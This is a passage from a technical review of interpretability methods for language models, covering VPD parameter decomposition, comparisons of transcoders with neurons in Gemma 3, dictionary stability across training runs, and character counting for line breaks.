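VPD also keeps SPD's importance g, which is 0 for a part that the model doesn't need at a given token and 1 for a part that has to stay. A single neural network computes all the importances from all the activations that enter the 24 matrices, including those at later tokens. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model has. The importances therefore come from a large network that nobody has interpreted, though researchers can check them with ablations.

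Training multiplies each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1, so a part with a g of 1 stays intact. The remainder always has a g of 0. The loss compares the output distributions of the masked and original models using the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. It does this once with random values of r and once with values chosen to do as much damage as possible.

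Two other terms push g towards zero. The first adds up the importances, but it can't prevent a part from combining two unrelated mechanisms, because if each mechanism is needed on a different 100 tokens, the total is 200 whether they share a part or not. The second term multiplies each part's total s by log₂(1 + s). This gives about 1,530 for one shared part and 1,332 in total for two separate parts, so separating the mechanisms lowers the loss.

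### Why every combination has to work

Suppose that on some input, part A raises a logit by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would pass with both labeled unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the logit by 3. VPD requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded parts is removed, wholly or partly, so both A and B must be labeled needed.

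Without this rule, a decomposition could be a lookup table with one part for each training example, built to give the right output on that example and labelled as unneeded on all others. One more part, labelled as unneeded on every example, could make the sum of the parts match the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every training output without describing the model. The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second, a model that contains both sets should give the right output on both.

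Testing every combination is impossible, and random masks, which SPD used, can miss the worst ones. Suppose 500 unneeded parts each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.09, but removing all the parts that subtract raises it by 5. VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting r step by step to increase the error.

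The same example shows why complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In theoretical models of superposition, inactive circuits produce small amounts of random interference, and a search that can choose a different r for every input can make this interference add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate VPD with the same r for a whole batch of text, so that the search has to find flaws that affect many inputs. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone might realistically want to make.

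### What the parts reproduce

Training started with 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token. The four layers have 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 live parts, from first to last. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of the second layer's MLP is partly faulty.

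They ran the model with different sets of parts, always without the remainder:

| Parts used | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

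The last column shows how far through its training the original model had the same loss. With each part multiplied by its importance, the model predicts text only as well as the original did after 9.4% of its training. Random masks keep about half of each unneeded part on average, and they give a clearly lower loss than removing those parts, so the unneeded parts must collectively do something useful.

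The 9.4% looks similar to the 10% that OpenAI's researchers measured for their GPT-4 dictionary. VPD replaces matrices throughout the model, whereas the dictionary replaced activations at a single layer. But the two models differ so much in size and training that the comparison is only rough.

The decomposition does worse against longer searches for damaging masks:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
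|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model gives tokens drawn from the original model's predictions 44% of their original probability, as a geometric average. At 160 steps, this falls to about one hundred-billionth of the original probability. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. Parts with an importance of 1 stay intact in all these tests, and each search uses the same r for 128 passages of 512 tokens. The failure at 160 steps is therefore unlikely to be only interference on individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that a better search during training might help.

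### Against transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. With each method's usual training, VPD raised the loss less at the same sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per reconstructed MLP, or total active parameters. They needed several measures because VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, while a cross-layer latent writes to several layers.

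However, this test favoured VPD. Transcoders normally learn to copy each MLP's output, while VPD trains on the model's final output, which is what the test measures. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared.

They trained these transcoders in three ways. In the first, each transcoder received the residual stream of the original model. In the second, it received a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. In the third, only one MLP was replaced at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders, tested in the setting used for training and in a different one:

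| Training | Same setting | Different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors passed on |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original inputs |
| One MLP at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A transcoder that faithfully copied its MLP would do about equally well in every setting. These transcoders had learned partly to correct one another's errors, which the original MLPs don't do. Cross-layer transcoders had the same problem.

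VPD's stability is an advantage, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. VPD's training masks random selections of matrices, which creates conditions much like those in all three tests. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the three settings would be a fairer comparison.

VPD's parts were about as interpretable as the latents of ordinary transcoders and more interpretable than those of transcoders trained on the final output. The measure was intruder detection, in which a language model sees several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. The result depends on counting a VPD part as active only when its importance is above 0.1, since the scores were much worse with lower importances included. This cut-off seems reasonable because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

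### Does a larger dictionary find more parts?

Enlarging a sparse dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. This effect, called feature splitting, makes it hard to say how many features a model has.

VPD's masks discourage splitting. Suppose a matrix copies a plane onto itself, and a decomposition has twelve parts v vᵀ whose directions are 15° apart. For an input along one of these directions, the matching part alone gives the right output, so the other eleven seem unneeded. But the twelve parts add up to 6 times the identity matrix, so the remainder needed to recover the original matrix is −5 times the identity. Removing only the remainder makes the output six times the correct size, which VPD's loss penalises. A transcoder doesn't have this constraint, because its inactive latents contribute nothing and its latents don't have to add up to the original weights.

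Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of available parts. The number of live parts stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, with similar sparsity and loss. In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary as it increased from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents. These VPD runs counted a part as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. That rule is no stricter than the earlier one, so it doesn't explain why the counts are below 9,972.

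They also compared the output directions in small and large dictionaries. For 57.0% of the latents in the small per-layer transcoder, the large one had at least two matches with a cosine similarity above 0.5. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%, but this could partly mean that VPD's parts rarely match between runs at all.

When the researchers reran each method from different random starting points and matched each part with its closest counterpart, they found the following average similarities:

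| Method | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |

VPD is therefore less stable than transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That may be true, but if so, researchers can't call a part from one run the model's mechanism without showing what it has in common with parts from other runs. The number of live parts stayed flat, which is better evidence against splitting than the 2.7%.

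### Attention that spans several heads

Transcoders replace MLPs, and the usual circuit graphs freeze the attention pattern. VPD splits the attention matrices the same way it splits the model's other weight matrices, and most of the resulting parts span several heads.

When the query and key matrices are sums of parts, a head's attention score from token t to token s is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query part i and a key part j:

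(v_i · x_t)(u_iᵀ R u_j)(v_j · x_s)

Here x_t and x_s are the inputs at the two tokens, u_i and u_j are the head's sections of the output directions, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The outer factors depend on the text, but the weights determine the middle one, so it shows, without any example prompts, at which distances a pair of parts can attract attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues studied the second layer, which has 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts. One query part is needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key part on 99.8%. The pair directs attention to recent tokens, because their middle factor is large at short distances and small or negative at longer ones. When the researchers ablated this query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them, not only in the layer's "previous token head", which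 would normally be credited with this behaviour. That head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Ablating other query parts had no visible effect.

The same query part also works with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. Some heads use this pair to attend a few tokens back, and one uses it to attend much further back. Another query part is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", and works with key parts for "it" and "there". This pair can detect phrases such as "it is" or "there are", but it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers did not ablate these two pairs, so the evidence for them comes only from the weights, activations and attention scores.

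If this is typical, the lists of attention heads used to describe circuits, such as the circuit for identifying indirect objects, may split one computation across several entries or combine several computations in one.

When a reader asked whether VPD relies on each mechanism being needed on only a few tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were used at every position. This could be a problem in a larger model, where some of the most important mechanisms could be active nearly all the time.

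### Six parts or 150?

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the smallest set of parts that keeps this prediction. In the first search, the prediction had to hold under random and damaging masks, and 150 parts were kept. The second search only multiplied each part by its importance, and kept six.

| Test | Probability of "her", 150 parts | Probability of "her", 6 parts |
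|---|---|---|
| Parts multiplied by importance | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Damaging masks, 4 search steps | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six parts carry, through the last layer's attention, the information that "princess" is female to the next token. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Nearly all of the six are also among the most influential parts in the larger graph. Together, the six still predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

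Applying the same procedure to "The prince lost his crown" also gives six parts. When the researchers used these parts on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that "his" is the default unless something in the sentence contradicts it.

But the six parts alone give "her" a much higher probability than the whole model does, because removing the rest of the model also removes parts that favour other words. Partly restoring certain combinations of the removed parts destroys the prediction. Pruning with random masks kept 14 parts, which failed in the same way.

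A second example is a more direct check. In "<u,v>", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating the relevant output parts of the second attention layer in the full model lowered this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the 158-part explanation left the probability at about 1.000 with parts multiplied by importance, but lowered it to 0.021 with damaging masks. Only the test with damaging masks showed that the explanation depended on these parts as much as the model did.

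Most methods for finding subnetworks do not use damaging masks, and many remove as much as they can while the model still gives the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think many published subnetworks leave out important parts of the mechanism. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small shows similar signs that it may be incomplete, since it can score above 100%, and a search for damaging removals found large differences from the full model. But the new experiments used VPD's parts on a few prompts, so they do not show how incomplete any particular published circuit is.

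The 150-part explanation is incomplete too, since damaging masks lower its probability from 1.000 to 0.443. Nobody has worked out what most of its parts do. The graph's connections are estimates from gradients on one input, so the graph can't be run in place of the model. A full explanation would have to describe how parts combine in the MLP's neurons, which the researchers have only begun to measure.

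### Rewriting one part

If VPD's parts are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer's MLP that are active mainly on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They chose one and changed what it writes, so that it strongly raises the logit of "o" and the model predicts a surprised face, ":o". With û as the output direction for "o", scaled to length 1, the new part is

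−α û vᵀ

The minus sign is there because the input's component along v is negative on emoticons, and α sets the strength of the edit.

The manual edit worked, but training with LoRA, which adds a trained low-rank matrix to the original weights, worked better when it had enough examples. With 10 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the edit on nearby tokens but larger ones across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the edit's side effects "similarly low" and mentions the remaining gap only in brackets.

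The researchers also chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts used only for them, so the example shows what is possible in a favourable case. The edit needed no training, but finding the parts took 400,000 training steps.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon study of the same model, trained selected parts instead of rewriting one by hand. Its author got better results after narrowing the selection to the one part whose label mentioned only German. This suggests that the labels can help people choose what to train, though it is a single exploratory case.

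### Larger models and smaller parts

VPD did much worse in an independent test on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, with an average of 32 active parts. On the Gemma matrix, VPD's intruder score was 0.20, the same as guessing. Different parts were also active on many of the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's own method, ASPD, scored 0.62 with an overlap of 0.03.

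ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of rank-one parts together, and each latent turns one part on or off. The parts must reproduce the matrix's own output, which gives a more direct training signal than the output of the whole model many layers later. Adding this requirement to VPD improved its scores, but they remained below ASPD's.

Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder can be seen as a parameter decomposition. Without biases, an active latent with input direction e and output direction d computes d(e · x), which is the rank-one matrix d eᵀ applied to x. The latent's activation determines whether this matrix is used. ASPD is more flexible because the direction that turns a part on can differ from the direction the part reads.

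These results show that VPD's interpretability may not carry over to larger models without changes, but not that ASPD is more faithful. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirements that the parts add up to the weights and survive different ablations, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They also compared their method with one that needs careful tuning, and they split one matrix at a time, whereas VPD was designed to split all of a model's matrices together.

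Another 2026 study examined single weights, the smallest possible parts of a model. The researchers defined a weight's role by the inputs on which ablating it changes the model's predictions. A language model wrote a short description of those inputs, and the weight counted as interpretable only if the description also worked on new text. The researchers tested two ordinary transformers and two sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. In the sparse models, 12–31% of weights passed, a higher share than in the ordinary models. The gap widened when the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions.

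Testing descriptions on new text is a stricter check than intruder detection, which only tests whether a part's examples have something in common. But ablating one weight at a time can miss a weight that has a backup, and the description covers when a weight matters, not what it computes. In an ordinary model, unlike a sparse one, a mechanism is usually spread over many weights and each weight contributes to many mechanisms, which suggests why VPD looks for directions across a whole matrix.

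## Transcoders and neurons in Gemma 3 4B

Researchers train sparse dictionaries because single neurons seem to be poor units of analysis, but most comparisons of dictionaries leave out neurons. Two studies from 2026 include them to measure how much a dictionary adds beyond the neurons a network already has. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, about half of the latents active on a typical token are close copies of single neurons.

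### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each part contributes to the difference between the logits of the two verbs, kept the parts with the largest contributions as the circuit, and set everything else to its average value. A good circuit preserves the difference when it runs alone, and removing it destroys the difference.

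Neurons had done badly in earlier tests like this, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. One was that earlier studies had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as its neurons. Each entry is a sum over all the hidden neurons, so there is no reason for it to have a meaning of its own. Hidden neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Using hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

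The other reason was how contributions were estimated. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on one sentence to its value on another, and averages the derivative of the logit difference over the steps. This is slow, and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one derivative. It treats the attention pattern, the normalisation and part of each nonlinearity as constants. When two varying quantities are multiplied, it halves the credit for each. Otherwise, in 3 × 4 = 12, each factor would get credit for the whole 12 and the total would be 24.

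With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the logit difference, and removing them destroyed it. SAE circuits were no smaller, even though they could include the SAE's unexplained remainder. But the test covers only four sentence templates and doesn't include transcoders.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups that Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find in another model. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer as expected in five of the six cases. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.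 The interventions are good evidence for the chosen neurons, but the account leaves out the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### One neuron, two directions

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, mostly in Gemma 3 4B. This model has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each. Its neurons are gated, which means that each one multiplies two readings of its input:

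a = σ(g) u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

The function σ is close to zero when g is negative and close to g when g is large, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly g times u. Suppose w_gate is (1, 0) and w_up is (0, 1). The input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 9, and (3, −3) gives about −9. The derivative of gu is u w_gate + g w_up, so the neuron is sensitive to the direction w_up + w_gate at the first input and to w_up − w_gate at the second. The neuron also writes in opposite directions for the two inputs, because its activation changes sign.

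Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two parts, one for positive and one for negative activations. A neuron that looks polysemantic may have one meaning for each sign. Keeping only the strongest of these 20,480 half-neurons and setting the rest to zero turns the MLP into a narrow transcoder with no additional training.

Splitting by sign doesn't remove all the ambiguity. In one test, a language model received ten text excerpts for each of two neurons or two latents and had to match another excerpt to one of the two. It did about as well with neurons as with latents when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

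### Latents that copy neurons

A transcoder latent also has an input direction and an output direction, so it can be compared directly with a half-neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't explain such a match. But the threshold is not strict, because even at 0.7, only about half of the squared length of the latent's direction lies along the neuron's direction.

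Google has published transcoders with about 262,000 latents per layer for all sizes of Gemma 3. Two thirds of the way through each model, at a threshold of 0.6, the sparser of these contain the following shares of neuron features:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
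| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other latents, so they make up a large share of the active latents despite being a small part of the dictionary. The 27B model has about 97,000 neuron features but only 43,008 half-neurons, so many of the features must be near-duplicates.

The figures are lower at a threshold of 0.7. Neuron features make up an average of 53% of activations in the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, compared with 22% in the first half. For the other transcoders, the second-half average ranges from 14% in Qwen 3 1.7B to 59% in a denser transcoder for Gemma 3 4B. "Half of what is active" is therefore a fair summary for the later layers of most Gemma and Qwen models, but not for every transcoder.

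Latents with weights similar to a neuron's usually behave like that neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 238 latents whose output direction closely matched a neuron's and tested how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the latent is active. The median AUC was 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was below 0.7 for 29% of the latents, but most of these had input directions unlike the neuron's. A neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron.

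### Copying the layer or keeping the prediction

Shabalin and Piotrowski next replaced the MLPs with their own strongest neurons, between 32 and 128 per token in each layer. This worked badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the squared error in the MLP's output was larger than the output's variance, so a constant would have done better. They then trained one matrix and one constant vector per layer to correct the result:

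ŷ = Wy + b

Here y is the output of the strongest neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, than they were with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output much better. Adding a skip connection and an extra correction for each neuron improved the reconstruction further but not the predictions.

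The two scores can rank replacements differently. Suppose, for example, that the output has two independent components, with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the smaller one. A replacement that copies only the larger component leaves 10% of the variance unexplained but ruins the prediction, while one that copies only the smaller component leaves 90% unexplained and keeps the prediction intact.

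Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be true, but the comparison favours the neurons. They received a correction for each layer with about 6.6 million weights, and its training loss included the KL divergence. The transcoders were trained only to copy each MLP's output and received no such correction. In the 67-million-parameter model, transcoders improved considerably once Bushnaq and colleagues trained them on the final output, so they might improve here too.

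In circuit graphs with 10 to 100 parts per token, Google's transcoders also explained more of each prediction without error nodes than neurons did, but the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves did not explain more than neurons.

### Word pairs that no neuron detects

A dictionary could still be worth training if it contained concepts that no neuron represents. To look for such concepts, Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks covering topics such as sentiment, computer code and language. For each task, they chose the most informative neuron and the most informative latent. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron was more informative on 70 tasks and the latent on 18, and the two were about equal on the rest.

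The exceptions were mostly tasks that involve detecting a pair of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", in the first six layers. The examples without the full pair contained one of its two words, so a detector for "security" alone would fail. The text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for neurons.

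The neurons do carry the information, but it is spread over several of them. In the first layer, the average AUC for separating the right pairs from the wrong ones was 0.891 for a single neuron, 0.988 for a single latent, and 0.991 for eight neurons together. A single latent can therefore capture information that the network distributes over several neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts. Neuron features are also rare in these layers, so the result doesn't contradict the findings from later layers.

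The results depend heavily on how the transcoder was trained. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B separated the pairs about equally well, but the chosen latent's top example contained the right pair 21.7% of the time in one and 2.6% in the other. The better one was trained to reconstruct the MLP's output even when it could use only the first part of its dictionary, with the cutoff chosen at random.

Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses a few of them for each token. In that model, the top example for the chosen neuron contained the right pair in 20.1% of cases. Nearly all the other results come from dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and from versions without chat training. Most leading open models are now mixtures of experts, so neurons may be more useful in those models than in Gemma 3.

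### The Jacobian in place of a linear region

The tests so far compare outputs, or the texts on which parts are active. To compare the computation itself, Shabalin and Piotrowski used Jacobians, as Olah did in his proposed training penalty. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is constant within each linear region. With Gemma's smooth gates, it changes continuously from one input to the next, but it still describes what the MLP does to small changes δ around a given input:

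MLP(x + δ) ≈ MLP(x) + J(x) δ

A transcoder, by contrast, has exact linear regions, because each latent is either zero or linear in the input. If e_f and d_f are the input and output directions of latent f, the transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over the latents that are active:

J_TC = Σ_f d_f e_fᵀ

With 47 active latents, this matrix has a rank of at most 47, while the MLP's Jacobian can have a rank of up to 2,560. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) had pointed out this mismatch for ReLU networks and added a skip connection, which can have full rank. In Pythia 160M, the skip connection reduced the rise in prediction loss from 1.23% to 0.73% and left the latents as interpretable as before.

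Shabalin and Piotrowski measure how closely two Jacobians agree by the cosine similarity of their entries. For the identity matrix and the block of nine ones in Olah's example, this similarity is 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the MLP and Google's sparser transcoder was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. A separate table gives 0.20 for the same transcoder and 0.30 for a denser one, so the exact level is uncertain. In the later layers of three Gemma models, the same number of neurons, with no training, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

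A matrix of rank 47 can have only limited similarity to the MLP's Jacobian, so a similarity of 0.3 is better than it sounds. If the Jacobian had 2,560 equal singular values, the best such matrix would have a similarity of only √(47/2560), or about 0.14. The real singular values are unequal, which allows a higher similarity, and the neurons come close to the highest possible.

The more important result is the gap between neuron features and the rest, but a Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes. If a function rises in small, flat steps, a straight line through them predicts the effect of any large change well, but its slope is wrong almost everywhere. Similarly, a latent could summarise how many neurons respond to a large change, such as replacing one word with another, and still fail this test. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how latents and neurons respond to larger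 interventions, so they haven't ruled this out.

They also looked at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. This would fit the shortcuts that Lange and colleagues found in their XOR network, but a latent can be faithful without resembling a neuron.

### Which latents come back in a second run

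Another way to test latents is to train the dictionary again from a different random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the input and output directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

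Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments of foreign words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

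Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same kind of test on transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. These keep the 64 strongest latents on each token. The last two columns follow from their counts:

| Latents in dictionary | Shared by both runs | Neuron features that are shared | Other latents that are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

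Making the dictionary 32 times larger only about doubled the number of shared latents, bringing it close to the number of half-neurons. Most of the shared latents were neuron features in the two smaller dictionaries, compared with slightly under half in the largest.

Part of the disagreement among the other latents comes from incomplete training. In the 262,144-latent dictionary, the input directions of neuron features had become unrelated to their random starting points. The other latents still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting points, with values spread over nearly the whole range. If a latent keeps a similarity of c to its random start in each of two runs, the two versions can have a similarity of at most about 1 − c² to each other, which is below 0.7 whenever c is above 0.55. Many latents therefore could not have counted as shared, whatever they had learned.

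A second training method, which gave a very different result, uses JumpReLU latents, which are zero unless their input passes a learned threshold. It moves most of the active latents far from their starting points. With 262,144 latents, about 67,000 were shared between runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 shared latents matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they cannot explain these latents. Their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong for this method, which is also the type Google used for Gemma 3.

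Initialization can also produce neuron features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized every latent's input direction near a neuron's, 92% of latents still had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's input direction after training, compared with 11% after random initialization. With 32 active latents, the unexplained variance was nearly the same, at 0.209 for the neuron initialization and 0.195 for the random one. Transcoders with very different latents can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well, so the number of neuron features in a transcoder partly depends on how it was trained.

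### Counting characters to the end of a line

Much of the text language models are trained on has a fixed maximum line width. To predict a line break, a model has to work out how many characters are left on the line and whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the line "element with atomic number 13, also called" has 42 characters, and adding "aluminum" would exceed the maximum width.

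In the first few layers, their dictionary had ten latents for the number of characters so far. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges got wider for higher counts. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a smooth, winding curve, which the ten latents divide into overlapping pieces. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance in these averages.

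The curve makes the next step much easier to describe. Some attention heads compare the count so far with the width of earlier lines. If the model stored each number as a single value, a head could only multiply the two, which would give 45 × 50 = 2,250 near the end of a short line and 60 × 100 = 6,000 in the middle of a long one. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of points relative to the other. In two dimensions, with the count i and the width k as angles on a circle, a rotation by r characters gives an attention score of

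cos(w(k − i − r))

which is highest when exactly r characters remain, whatever the width. The model uses several such heads with different values of r, and together they give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the count within the six dimensions with another count, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. They also found that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, disrupted the prediction. They think both descriptions are correct, but that describing the curve as many separate latents imposes a "complexity tax". However, they found the latents before the curve, because an initial attempt with patching and linear probes had made little progress.

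Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, using lines of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to widths of 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, they picked the eight latents with the clearest peaks at particular positions. Seven each closely tracked the activation of a single neuron that peaked at the same position, and the eighth had no matching neuron. Most of the seven were neuron features by the usual definition.

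This helps with a problem from the circle example in the section on InceptionV1, where a dictionary could divide the circle at any points. If latents copy neurons, the neurons determine where the pieces lie. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in Haiku in nearly the same way, which copying could explain. But they attribute the curve mainly to attention heads, and they did not compare their latents with single neurons.

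The seven out of eight also come from a favourable selection. A looser search over all 34 layers found 142 latents with a peak, only 27 of which were neuron features. The neurons in layer 20 may also not do the counting. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that interventions on the count have a stronger effect in the first six layers, and that removing the later neurons only slightly reduces the accuracy of line breaks. The count is just easier to see in later layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) likewise found that a linear probe could read the position best in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, compared with layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B.

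### Three neurons for "red"

One example shows what a transcoder can add even in a late layer. When Gemma 3 4B is prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activate, but none responds only to "red". Neuron 5039 is also active on words such as "transparent" and "visibility", neuron 7405 on colours in general, and neuron 10102 on similar-sounding pieces of text such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

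A transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained has two latents whose strongest activations are all on the word "red", and neither is a neuron feature. The output direction of one is approximately

0.68 n₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 n₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 n₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 n₄₁₃₇

where n stands for each neuron's output direction. This sum has a similarity of 0.85 to the latent, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The colour neuron supplies the information that separates "red" from "transparent".

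Google's transcoder produced no such latent for the same prompt. Its circuit graph contained copies of the three neurons, and the copy of neuron 5039 mixed "red" with "transparent" as the neuron does. A transcoder can therefore separate a neuron's meanings, but doesn't always. This evidence comes from a single prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the combination functions as one feature in the model itself.

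They also trained transcoders in which each latent belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest. This restriction raised the unexplained variance only from 0.195 to 0.221, so a transcoder can sort a neuron's activations by meaning while keeping each latent tied to its neuron. A transcoder may not be necessary for this, because a language model could tell apart the groups of text these latents produced with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for groups from k-means, a standard clustering method.

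## Addition in Llama-3.1-8B

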